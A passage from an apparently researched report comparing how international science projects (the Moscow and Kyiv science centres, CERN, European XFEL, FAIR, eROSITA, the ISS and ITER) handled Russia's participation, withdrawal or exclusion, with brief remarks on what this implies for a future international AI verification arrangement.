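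Russia had a seat on that board, but the funders decided among themselves which projects to pay for. Its main power was choosing beforehand which proposals to let through. Four biological institutes under its defence ministry never submitted proposals, so the Americans could not reach some of the scientists who probably worried them most.

Work could begin once the board had approved a project and the centre's executive director had signed the agreement. The institute sent financial and technical reports every quarter. After checking the financial reports, the centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which presumably made it harder for anyone else to take some of the money. The institute could receive no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating.

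Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Fifty days of grant work therefore paid about as much as an average Russian earned in a year of 250 working days.

### What the auditors could see

At least once during each project, the centre's specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with financial reports, and looked at prototypes and experimental results. Most of these inspectors were Russian or Ukrainian, and the US State Department said the majority had once been weapons scientists.

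The State Department also sent auditors from the Pentagon, who carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts went along on 44 of them to judge whether the research matched the hours claimed. Some scientists had copied the planned hours onto their timesheets, although the experts thought many had worked longer than that. At one Russian institute, some scientists did not have enough evidence to support the hours they had charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. The worst case the Kyiv centre reported was a man who charged for time he spent in hospital and then paid the money back.

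GAO reviewed 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centres were following their procedures. But the procedures left large gaps:

- Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which was enough time to tidy up the records.
- They could see records of the funded project but not of the institute's other work, so they could not check whether someone else was paying a scientist for the same hours.
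- Nothing in the project agreements stopped a Russian scientist from continuing to work on nuclear weapons, and three-quarters of the senior scientists spent 100 days or less on American-funded projects in 2000.

Host governments could also make audits difficult without formally refusing them. A White House budget review in the mid-2000s noted that auditors had cancelled visits to Uzbekistan because its government did not help with their visas.

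### The money and the people

By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects.

| Source (millions of dollars) | Both centres | Moscow | Kyiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 159.3 | 126.6 | 32.7 |
| European Union | 104.6 | 98.3 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 37.1 | 36.4 | 0.7 |
| Other countries | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.1 |
| Private companies | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
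| All sources | 328.5 | 283.2 | 45.3 |

By the end of 2000 the State Department had funded 590 projects, on subjects such as cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental cleanup, which employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. Projects from all funders employed about 21,000. Nobody knew how many scientists the centres wanted to reach in total, so estimates of the share they reached range from 28 to 70 per cent. The State Department guessed about half.

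The Moscow centre's annual budget had passed $70 million by 2001, but contributions for projects began to fall two years later. The centre's first executive director, Schweitzer (2012), says that it received more than $1 billion and involved more than 30,000 former weapons scientists over its life in Russia. That is about $33,000 per scientist over nearly two decades, before subtracting the cost of equipment and the pay of civilian colleagues.

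### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

The centres could count scientists and projects, but the spread of weapons knowledge, which they wanted to prevent, rarely leaves a record. GAO's *Programs Designed to Reduce the Threat Posed by Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reported that the State and Energy departments had difficulty proving conclusively that their programmes were stopping it.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) is the best attempt to measure the effect. Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. About a fifth of the sample said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. The share was 12 per cent among scientists with a Western grant and 25 per cent among the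 others.

With about 300 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the grants made the difference. Scientists who apply for Western money may already prefer working with the West. Comparing grant winners with applicants who were refused would be fairer, but only about 70 people in the sample had been refused, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with those who never applied. Scientists who had only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Contact with Western colleagues or an existing preference for the West might explain it.

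The survey has other weaknesses. The State Department's science centre programme paid for it, and a result showing no benefit would have been awkward for the programme. Russia's nuclear ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people governments feared most. And scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran might not have taken one. The survey is still moderately good evidence that the grants helped, and probably the best available.

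Critics thought the money might be keeping weapons institutes alive. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that US congressional investigators had found American money helping these institutes to recruit younger scientists. That finding came from a 2008 review of a similar Energy Department programme, not of the science centres (Government Executive, *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*, 2008). But the centres also paid some of the institutes' overheads, and American reviewers had long recognised the risk. Adriaan van der Meer, then the ISTC's director, replied that the centre had built a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories (Lincoln Daily News, 2011).

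### Why Russia left

The Russian parliament never ratified the ISTC agreement. In December 1993 the parties signed a protocol that applied it provisionally, and the centre ran on that basis from March 1994. This arrangement meant that a president could withdraw Russia without asking parliament.

By 2006 Russian officials were saying that the centre had finished its job. After years of strong economic growth, the government could pay its own scientists again. Their deeper objection was to what the agreement implied about Russia. Lev Ryabev, Russia's representative on the governing board, told American diplomats in December 2009 that it in effect labelled his country a proliferation threat, and that this stigma had become a serious problem. A leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Working Group on Transformation* (2009), records his remarks.

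Russia wanted everyone to agree that its scientists were no longer a threat, and the Americans offered a joint statement saying so to spare it embarrassment. The European Union objected because its law allowed it to help Russia only on the grounds that the scientists still needed redirecting away from weapons work, and the statement would have undermined its legal case for funding the centre. The board settled for weaker wording and a working group.

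Russia also objected to the centre's privileges. The centre paid no tax and had customs privileges and legal immunities like those of other international organisations. An official of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, told the Americans that the economic privileges belonged to an earlier time. The funders were reluctant to renegotiate the agreement because they feared losing the privileges altogether. They also wanted Russia to pay more towards the projects, even though it was the country under inspection.

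Access was probably the hardest problem to solve, because the two governments wanted opposite things. A State Department official told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that work with former biological weapons scientists had given the United States greater access and transparency. The US government saw this as a reason to keep paying. Russian security agencies worried that the same access exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*.

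President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal on 11 August 2010 without giving a reason. A diplomatic note confirmed it in July 2011, and the Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably that the centre no longer had a champion in the Russian government. Rosatom, its former patron, had more profitable business elsewhere. His explanation fits the slow pace of the exit, though as a former director he might be expected to blame neglect rather than hostility.

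### Astana and Kyiv

The ISTC moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and its remaining parties signed a new agreement in December 2015. The agreement's preamble (reproduced in European Commission, 2016) cites a UN Security Council resolution that forbids all states from helping non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. This gave the centre's work a basis that did not single out one country's scientists as a danger.

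The Kyiv centre now mainly trains people to handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In September 2025 it ran an EU-funded course in Azerbaijan for emergency medical staff. Russia has repeatedly accused the centre of helping to develop biological weapons in Ukraine. *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz, 2026) calls these allegations unfounded.

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the STCU but not the ISTC. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the same general reason for all of them, that they no longer serve American interests. Under the memorandum, available from the Federal Register, departments must withdraw as soon as possible. There seems to be no public confirmation that the withdrawal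 from the STCU has taken legal effect, but Trump also told American agencies to stop taking part and paying. Two unnamed Western officials saw a tangible risk in the decision, according to Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*.

### Was it recovery or resentment?

The Moscow centre operated on unequal terms, with foreign governments paying and inspecting while Russia supplied the people and institutes under inspection. Russia accepted these terms when it was poor but lost interest when it recovered. In 2013 it similarly ended a related programme, in which the United States paid to dismantle old Russian weapons, by letting the agreement expire and accepting only a narrower replacement.

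Recovery cannot be the whole explanation, because Kazakhstan also grew much richer from oil and still took the centre in. Kazakhstan had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, so foreign visitors to its laboratories could learn much less of military value than they could in Russia. In Kyiv, the main funder decided to leave, while Ukraine, the recipient, stayed. Such an arrangement can fail if either the donor or the recipient withdraws, and a donor that no longer fears the scientists has little reason to keep paying them.

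Russia did not leave because relations with the United States had broken down. In April 2010, four months before his decree, Medvedev signed the New START treaty with President Barack Obama, which let each country make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Russia was therefore willing to admit American inspectors to its missile bases when Russian inspectors could visit American bases. The comparison is imperfect because bases and laboratories hold different secrets, but it suggests that Russia objected more to one-sided inspection than to inspection itself.

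An AI verifier could have the same weakness if China accepted American money or chips in return for checks on its data centres but not on America's. Chinese officials would have less reason to put up with the checks once their own industry could replace what the Americans supplied.

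## Why could CERN end its work with Russia?

Russia chose to leave the Moscow science centre. At CERN, other countries made the decision, and Russia had no vote. They only had to give six months' notice to end a cooperation agreement, rather than expel Russia.

### From suspension to exit

Even so, CERN took 33 months from the invasion to end its work with Russia. CERN's June 2022 resolution on Russia sets out the early steps, and CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) records the final decision.

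- 8 March 2022: the Council suspended Russia's Observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes.
- 25 March 2022: it stopped CERN scientists from sitting on the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions. It also stopped giving contracts of association, which visiting researchers need, to newcomers from those countries' institutes.
- 16 June 2022: it declared that it intended to end the agreement with Russia on its expiry in 2024, but left itself room to change its mind. It said the same about Belarus.
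- 15 December 2023: it voted to end both agreements, along with the separate memoranda under which institutes in the two countries took part in experiments.
- 27 June 2024: cooperation with Belarus ended.
- 30 November 2024: cooperation with Russia ended.

CERN and Russia signed their latest five-year agreement in 2019. It would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave written notice at least six months before the end. If the Council had done nothing, Russian institutes could have stayed until 2029, so it is slightly misleading to say that CERN let the agreement lapse. Ending it took the votes of two-thirds of all member states, which meant 16 of the 23 at the time.

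CERN does not publish its votes, but the Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reported that 17 states voted in a secret ballot to end the agreements, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. It called the majority overwhelming, and by its count no state voted against. Because abstentions count against such a motion, however, the decision passed with only one vote to spare. If two more states had abstained, the motion would have failed. The Council could then have tried again on Russia before the May 2024 deadline for notice, but the deadline for Belarus was only twelve days away.

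Russia worked with CERN under a cooperation agreement, so the Council could end the work without proving that Russia had breached an obligation. Removing a member state would have been harder, because the Council would have had to prove that the state had breached its obligations, and invading another country does not clearly breach a convention about particle physics.

According to The Geneva Observer, CERN had taken such a step only once before, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution. Russia can veto such resolutions, so this time the member states had to act without one.

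### People and money

In September 2024 CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, said the break would affect fewer than 500 scientists, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). Before the war, roughly 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked there.

Much of the difference comes from the several hundred scientists from JINR, the institute at Dubna, who were counted in the 1,000 but could stay. Physics Today reports that about 90 others had found jobs at institutes in Europe or the United States. The rest had presumably left as their projects ended, and CERN had admitted nobody from Russian institutes since March 2022 to replace them. The number was below 350 on the day before the break, and most of these people did not live in Geneva, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

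That is about 2 per cent of the 17,000 researchers who take part in CERN's work, but some were hard to replace. The Geneva Observer reported that in August 2023 CERN had told the Council in confidence that 55 Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" for running the Large Hadron Collider. CERN prioritised finding new employers for such people, and for a few dozen who could not or would not go home. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but CERN let them use its data for one more year to finish their theses.

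The money was easier to replace. Russia had paid 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards the collider's experiments, about 4.5 per cent of their running costs. It had also promised in-kind contributions to the upgrade of the collider and its detectors. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, valued these at 50 million francs, while Dawn reported a value of 40 million. At the higher value, the total loss to CERN and its partners over ten years would be 73 million francs, or about 6 per cent of CERN's budget for a single year. Member states were to cover Russia's share of the running costs, and CERN was to replace the contributions to the upgrade. Marsollier expected no delay.

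Russia had helped build the collider, which gave its scientists a place in the experiments but no share in the machine. The parts it had supplied stayed at CERN, including brass in the CMS detector that workers made by melting down more than a million shell casings from the Soviet Navy's wartime stock.

### Whose name goes on the paper

Papers from CERN's largest experiments have thousands of authors and normally list their institutes. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukrainian physicists did not want their names beside those of Russian institutes that had publicly supported the war.

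A representative of Ukraine at CERN gives his side of the dispute in ZN.UA's *False Neutrality Of Russian Science*. By late summer 2022, he writes, the managers of CERN and its experiments had told Ukrainians they could either sign papers alongside the Russian institutes or stop signing them. Young Ukrainian scientists campaigned publicly to leave the Russian institutes out instead, and that option won the vote in every large experiment in early 2023.

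Russian scientists could still appear as authors under their own names. This was a reasonable compromise because it denied credit to institutes that had endorsed the war without taking it from physicists who had designed parts of the detectors. The experiments took about a year to reach it, even though it cost nothing and involved no secrets.

### Should CERN have done it?

John Ellis, a theorist who worked at CERN for 38 years, told The Geneva Observer that the laboratory had thrown away its purpose as "a force for peace". The Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who oppose such sanctions, argued that these measures put no pressure on the Russian government and isolate colleagues who had condemned the war at some personal risk. Critics also pointed out that CERN had not punished the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, or American allies for the war in Iraq.

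Supporters of ending the work replied that the Russian institutes had taken sides, so CERN could not treat them as neutral. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, mostly at the US National Science Foundation, told Physics Today that this was a "hot war" rather than a cold one. He expected relations to resume when the war ended.

The critics are probably right that the break did little to restrain Moscow. Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, called the return of Russian scientists a gift to the country, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, a reprint of an investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant. He may have been playing down a loss. The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's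 decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But the member states had reasons to act that did not depend on changing Russian policy, including their support for Ukraine.

The Science4Peace Forum asked whether countries such as China would still invest in projects that could later exclude them. China takes part in CERN's work under a cooperation agreement, as Russia did, so its institutes face the same legal risk. China was already planning its own large collider before the Council voted, so it would be hard to tell how much CERN's decision has influenced China.

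### The exception at Dubna

CERN treats JINR as an international organisation, although nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia, according to figures the Ukrainian physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova gave Physics Today.

In March 2022 the Council suspended JINR's Observer status, ended joint events and banned new collaborations. It left its agreement with JINR in place, but voted twice in 2024 on whether to end it before it renewed automatically in January 2025. According to T-invariant, the March motion failed because Germany abstained, and the June motion failed because only 13 of the 23 states supported it, three fewer than needed.

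Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* also reported that the June motion fell short of two-thirds, with many countries abstaining and only Hungary clearly opposed. If both reports are accurate, nine states abstained, and at least four states that had voted to cut ties with Russia did not vote to cut ties with JINR. CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records only the decision "not to terminate" the agreement.

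CERN's agreements with outside partners renew automatically unless two-thirds of its member states vote to end them. This protects the partners, because eight of the 23 states can keep an agreement in force by not voting to end it. Only six states withheld their votes in Russia's case, so its agreement ended. JINR's agreement continued because ten did.

#### The case against JINR

According to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026), JINR is across the Volga from Raduga, a missile design bureau, and the plant that builds Raduga's missiles. One of those missiles, a Kh-101, hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Hryn'ova writes that JINR has worked with these companies on training, research and infrastructure, and has pursued drone-engine development with a Russian industrial group. By her count, JINR also works with at least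 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions.

Borys Grynyov, the leader of Ukraine's delegation at CERN, had represented his country at JINR for more than twenty years. He called CERN's agreement with the institute a back door for Russian spies. Vladimir Putin visited JINR in June 2024, a week before the Council voted, and held a meeting there on science and technology. Grynyov and Hryn'ova both cited the visit as evidence of JINR's ties to the Russian state.

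The links to local arms makers seem well documented, partly because Hryn'ova draws on JINR's own published research plans. She also claims that the institute's cooperation sped up the design and production of missiles and bombs. That is harder to establish, and it is harder still to establish whether anything learned at CERN contributed. CERN publishes its results, so the greater risk is probably that people bring home practical skills in electronics and detector building.

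#### The case for JINR

CERN's defence has been brief. Marsollier told Swissinfo that CERN does only peaceful research, that JINR is organised internationally, and that CERN's relations with it were by then symbolic. The arrangement covers several hundred scientists, so "symbolic" seems too weak a word.

Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, values the agreement as a channel of communication that governments can widen after the war. His colleague Sasha Glazov, who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today he worries that young scientists who cannot work at CERN may go to China or use their skills for the Russian military.

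The channel is narrow, however, and is likely to get narrower. Mnich (2024) explains in *Report from CERN* that people from JINR may continue in experiments that are already under way, but the ban on new projects remains. Only people who were involved before the war can take part, so the students Glazov worries about are already excluded. A scientist from a Moscow institute can't easily return to CERN by joining JINR either, because CERN issues no new passes and, T-invariant reported, Kovalchuk had forbidden staff under his control to try. Like Grynyov, Kovalchuk did not want JINR to become a way round the break, but his reasons were very different.

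Ukraine placed JINR under sanctions on 8 August 2025, but CERN has not followed. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting scientists that was still online in mid-2026, confirms that JINR still takes part and that the limits of March 2022 still apply. CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), which covers the June meeting, lists no decision on JINR or Russia. If the agreement renewed on its usual terms, it runs until January 2030.

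### Laboratories where Russia owned a share

Russia was in a much stronger legal position at two laboratories in Germany, European XFEL and FAIR. Cramer writes in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that they had the deepest Russian links of any in Europe. Both date from the early 2000s, when Berlin and Moscow were close.

European XFEL, near Hamburg, produces X-ray flashes short enough to record how molecules move. Russia paid 26 per cent of its construction cost, Germany paid 57 per cent, and each of the other partners paid 1 to 3 per cent, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Physics World reported during construction that Russia had offered another €50 million to help fill a funding gap, which brought its share to about €300 million.

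In March 2022 the laboratory froze its collaborations with Russian institutes and banned new ones. But Russia had signed the convention that set up XFEL, and it remained a party. Germany's research ministry promised to keep meeting its obligations under international law at both XFEL and FAIR, according to Science|Business' *Germany sets out new details of scientific sanctions against Russia*.

FAIR is an accelerator centre under construction in Darmstadt, and its Russian shareholder is Rosatom. On 17 March 2022 the European shareholders froze all activities with Russia (FAIR, 2022). FAIR later cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers, which had been making components for the accelerators and experiments. According to FAIR's page on Russia's role, independent lawyers found no grounds in international or company law for excluding Russia, so FAIR could not cancel Rosatom's shareholding.

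Russia had a smaller stake in ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, where it contributed 6 per cent of the budget. Science|Business reported in 2022 that ESRF had suspended new and existing collaborations with Russia, but that the country was still a member.

There seems to be no clear public account of what Russia has paid these three laboratories since 2022. At XFEL, the partners divide the operating costs by a formula that reflects both their shares and their use of the machine, so if Russian scientists cannot use it, Russia's part should fall and the others' should rise. FAIR had to buy the cancelled components from new suppliers. Germany, its largest shareholder, agreed in 2023 to contribute roughly another €500 million, but the project was already well over budget before the war, so only part of that can be the cost of replacing Russia.

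Owning a share therefore protected Russia's legal position but not its scientists' access. That legal position will matter more if relations improve, because the partners at XFEL and FAIR could lift their suspensions with Russia still a shareholder, whereas CERN would have to negotiate a new agreement and win a two-thirds vote for it. A government that joined an AI verifier would get very little from its share while its access was suspended, because it could no longer check what the machine was doing.

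### A telescope that either side could stop

eROSITA is a German X-ray telescope on a Russian satellite, Spektr-RG, which Russia launched in July 2019. Each country had paid for its own hardware, and they had divided the data by giving German scientists one half of the sky and Russian scientists the other.

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, the German team put its eROSITA telescope into safe mode, in which it stops observing but can be switched on again. It had completed four of its eight planned surveys of the sky. Germany could not bring the telescope home or stop Russia from flying the satellite, and a Russian telescope on board kept observing.

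That June, Dmitry Rogozin, who by then ran Roscosmos, said Russia would restart eROSITA without German consent. Russian astronomers objected that people who had not built the telescope might damage it. It has apparently stayed off. Neither country compensated the other. Germany gave up half of the survey it had built the telescope to make, and Russian astronomers lost the same observing time on their side of the sky.

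## Why did the ISS and ITER keep Russia?

CERN could replace most of what it lost when it ended its work with Russia. NASA could not do the same in 2022, because the International Space Station needed Russian engines to stay in orbit. The Russian modules, in turn, got most of their electricity from the American side. ITER needed Russia less, but its treaty had no provision for expelling a Member.

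### Engines and electricity

The ISS orbits at about 400 kilometres, where there is still enough air to slow it down, and it can lose up to two kilometres of altitude a month. It then needs a push back up, called a reboost. The annex to the Intergovernmental Agreement assigns reboosts to Russia and Europe but not to the United States. The last European cargo ship that could do them flew in 2014.

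| Function | Main supplier in early 2022 | What the other side had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reboost | Russia, with Progress cargo ships and the Zvezda module | An American cargo ship had made one short test burn |
| Pointing the station the right way | American gyroscopes, with Russian thrusters when these reach their limit | No full substitute on either side |
| Electricity | American solar arrays | Smaller arrays on some Russian modules |
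| Carrying crews | Both | Each could use the other's spacecraft |
| Communications | Both | Each could use part of the other's network |

Raising a circular orbit of radius $a$ by a small amount $\Delta a$ takes a change in speed of about

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{v}{2a}\,\Delta a.$$

The station travels at about 7,660 metres per second on an orbit with a radius of roughly 6,790 kilometres, so raising it by one kilometre takes a velocity change of about 0.56 metres per second. If it lost two kilometres of height a month, a station of some 420 tonnes would need around two tonnes of propellant a year to make up the loss. That is a modest amount, and it is harder to have suitable engines in the right place. A Progress docked at the rear of Zvezda pushes along the station's long axis, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant explains in *МКС еще полетает*.

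The station's partners came to depend on each other more than they had planned. NASA's 1998 memorandum with the Russian Space Agency lists a Russian power platform that would have supplied an average of 19 kilowatts, alongside 75 from the American arrays. Russia never launched it. NASA later began work on an American propulsion module, but cancelled it in 2001 when the station was over budget. Both sides saved money by relying on a partner, and twenty years later neither could easily run the station alone.

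### Threats without notice

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would stop the ISS falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He added that the station did not fly over Russia, although it does cross the south of the country. Elon Musk replied to one of his messages with the SpaceX logo, apparently to suggest that SpaceX could do the job. In April 2022 Rogozin said that normal relations on the station would return only when the West lifted its sanctions. His successor, Yuri Borisov, told Vladimir Putin on 26 July that Russia had decided to leave the project after 2024.

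NASA said it had received no official notice of a withdrawal. Roscosmos had signed the agreement to exchange crew seats less than two weeks earlier, so its staff were planning joint flights while its leaders talked about leaving.

Under Article 28 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, a state can leave after giving at least one year's written notice to the United States, which keeps the treaty documents. The Partners must then try to agree on the terms of withdrawal, but the state can leave even if they fail. Only Canada has to hand anything over if it leaves. It must let the United States use its robotic arm and related equipment, and supply any drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests. The United States must pay adequate compensation for what Canada transfers.

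Russia has no such duty, although its engines were harder to replace than the arm. It could have left with a year's notice and kept ownership of Zvezda. The other Partners had no right to remove Russia, because the agreement has no procedure for suspending or expelling a Partner.

Leaving would have been difficult for Russia too. A detached Russian segment would have had engines and living quarters but probably too little power for much research, and Russia had no other station to send people to. Days after the invasion, Kathy Lueders, then NASA's head of space operations, said it would be very difficult for the United States to run the station alone. NASA also said new American export controls still allowed civil space cooperation with Russia.

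### American substitutes

NASA did start to reduce its dependence on Russia. In June 2022 a Cygnus, a cargo ship built by the American company Northrop Grumman, fired its engine for five minutes and raised the station's average altitude by about half a kilometre. That offset roughly a week of air resistance at the higher rate of loss. A SpaceX Dragon did a similar test in November 2024. In September 2025 another Dragon, carrying extra engines and separate propellant for them, began a longer series of reboosts.

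Bringing the station down safely into an empty part of the ocean takes much more thrust than routine reboosts. NASA had expected to use several Russian Progress ships for this, but in June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a special deorbit vehicle.

These craft have made the station less dependent on Russia for maintaining its altitude, but they do not replace everything the Russian segment does. Russia also still wants to provide reboosts. According to Kommersant, it plans to stop using the leaking tunnel behind Zvezda as a crew passage but keep the port at its far end, so that a Progress spacecraft can continue to push the station from there.

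### An end date that keeps moving

Russia told NASA in 2023 that it would stay in the ISS program until 2028. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, confirmed the date in the summer of 2025, during the first visit to the United States by a Russian space chief since 2018. He said the two sides would also work on deorbiting the station by 2030, according to The Moscow Times.

A year later Bakanov agreed to continue through 2030, the date the other Partners had accepted between 2021 and 2023. NASA confirmed his account, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. But the two agencies signed nothing, the Russian television channel Zvezda reported in *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). Russia has therefore made a political promise, and it could still leave with a year's notice.

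The station's 2030 end date may also be pushed back. In March 2026 a US Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would keep the station until 30 September 2032. *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032* reports that the committee wanted to avoid "ceding leadership to China before commercial stations are ready". The bill would also require the station and a commercial successor to operate together for at least a year. Tribou noted in *Congress’ updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032* that the bill still needed the approval of the full Senate, the House of Representatives and the president.

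Russia also seems willing to continue. Denis Manturov, its first deputy prime minister, said in October 2026 that Russia and its partners were discussing operating the station until 2032, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*. Bakanov expected the station to come down in 2031 or 2032. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028, but that module alone will not replace the ISS. Both countries are keeping the ISS partly because their new stations are not ready. For the United States, rivalry with China has also become a reason to keep working with Russia.

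### No way to expel a Member from ITER

None of the 29 articles of the ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets the Council suspend or expel a Member. The treaty can end early only if all the parties, including Russia, agree.

The general law of treaties also allows the other parties, if they agree unanimously, to suspend or end a treaty's operation towards a party that commits a material breach. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not break its promises about fusion, and China and India would have had to agree.

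A Member can leave ITER voluntarily but saves little by doing so. Under Article 26, any Member except Euratom, the Host Party, may give notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a point it reached in October 2017. A Member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction and, if it leaves after the reactor starts operating, its share of the dismantling cost. If Russia had given notice in March 2022, it would have remained a Member until the end of 2023 and would still have had to supply its magnets, but it would have lost its say over how the others used them.

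These duties would be hard to enforce. In a dispute, the Council's chair can be asked to mediate and has to finish within about three months. The result is only a recommendation, and the case goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. A Member determined to stop paying probably could, but it would damage its reputation and lose its place in the experiments.

### Russian parts and European sanctions

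Russia kept delivering parts to ITER. The largest was a ring-shaped superconducting magnet about nine metres across, one of six that help to control the shape and position of the plasma. It left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached ITER in February 2023. Russia was also still working on openings for the upper part of the vacuum vessel in 2023, according to the ITER Organization's annual report for that year.

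In its April 2022 sanctions, the European Union banned support from EU, Euratom and national programmes for organisations that the Russian state mostly owns. It explicitly exempted cooperation under the ITER agreement and intergovernmental space programmes. Its rules on sensitive exports also allow national authorities to license goods for civil nuclear cooperation, including research.

EU sanctions still made everyday work harder. The EU closed its airspace to Russian airlines, barred most Russian hauliers and Russian-flagged ships, and cut several large Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system. Some of these rules have exceptions, but engineers could no longer fly directly from Moscow to France, and suppliers could not simply send components by Russian lorry. There seems to be no detailed public account of how much this slowed the work or how Russia gets its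 cash contributions to ITER. In November 2024 the ITER Council said that all Members were meeting their commitments, which suggests that the money arrives, though perhaps not always on time.

Russia was one of the seven Members represented at the November 2025 Council meeting, according to the ITER Organization. A year later the head of Rosatom was still publicly promoting Russia's part in the project, and there is no sign that any Member has tried to end Russia's participation.

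ITER could probably have survived without Russia. By 2022 Russia had supplied most of the superconductor it owed, and Europe had a factory on the site that was making four of the other ring-shaped magnets. The remaining Members would have had to find new suppliers and pay for Russia's unfinished parts, further delaying a project that was already repairing defective components. The delay and expense were a good reason to keep Russia, but NASA would have faced an emergency without it.

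### Ten cases compared

Unlike the ISS and ITER, the European Mars project ExoMars dropped Russia, even though it depended heavily on Russian hardware. Russia was to supply the rocket and landing craft for a European rover due to leave for Mars in September 2022. The European Space Agency suspended the cooperation in March of that year and ended it in July. The rover went into storage, and the agency now plans to launch it in 2028 with a European lander.

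The table leaves out the Moscow science centre, which Russia had already left, and SESAME, where it is only an observer.

| Facility or project | Russia's legal status in early 2022 | Technical dependence | Russia's cost share | Host | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Partner and owner of modules | High on both sides | Its own segment and a share of common costs | None in orbit | Work continued |
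| ITER | Member | Moderate | 9.1% of construction | France | Work continued |
| IIASA | Member, through its academy | Very low | Membership dues | Austria | Still a member |
| CERN and Russian institutes | Cooperation agreement, Observer | Low, except for some experts | About 4.5% of the collider experiments' running costs | Switzerland and France | Ended in 2024 |
| CERN and JINR | JINR had its own agreement | Low | Unclear | Switzerland and France | Existing work continued, without new projects |
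| European XFEL | Shareholder and treaty party | Low | 26% of construction | Germany | Work frozen, shareholding kept |
| FAIR | Shareholder and treaty party | Moderate, with parts on order | Roughly a sixth in the original plan | Germany | Work frozen, shareholding kept |
| ESRF | Member | Low | 6% of the budget | France | Work frozen, still a member in 2022 |
| eROSITA | Partner of the German team | Complete on both sides | Its own hardware | None, on a Russian satellite | Observations stopped |
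| ExoMars | Partner of the European Space Agency | High for Europe | Its own hardware | None | Ended in 2022 |

#### Treaty rights

As far as the public record shows, Russia kept its formal place in all six organisations or partnerships where it was a Partner, member or shareholder. Where it had only an agreement for particular work, as at CERN and in ExoMars, the other side could end the agreement.

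This explains very well who remained a member, but not who could keep working. Russia had much the same rights at European XFEL, FAIR and ESRF as at ITER, but its scientists lost their access. JINR, by contrast, had no share in CERN, but its people stayed because too few member states voted to end its agreement.

#### Dependence

The space station is the best evidence that partners kept Russia because they depended on it. CERN also fits this explanation, since it could manage without Russia and ended their cooperation. But IIASA kept Russia although it hardly needed it, and ExoMars and eROSITA stopped even though neither could continue without Russian hardware.

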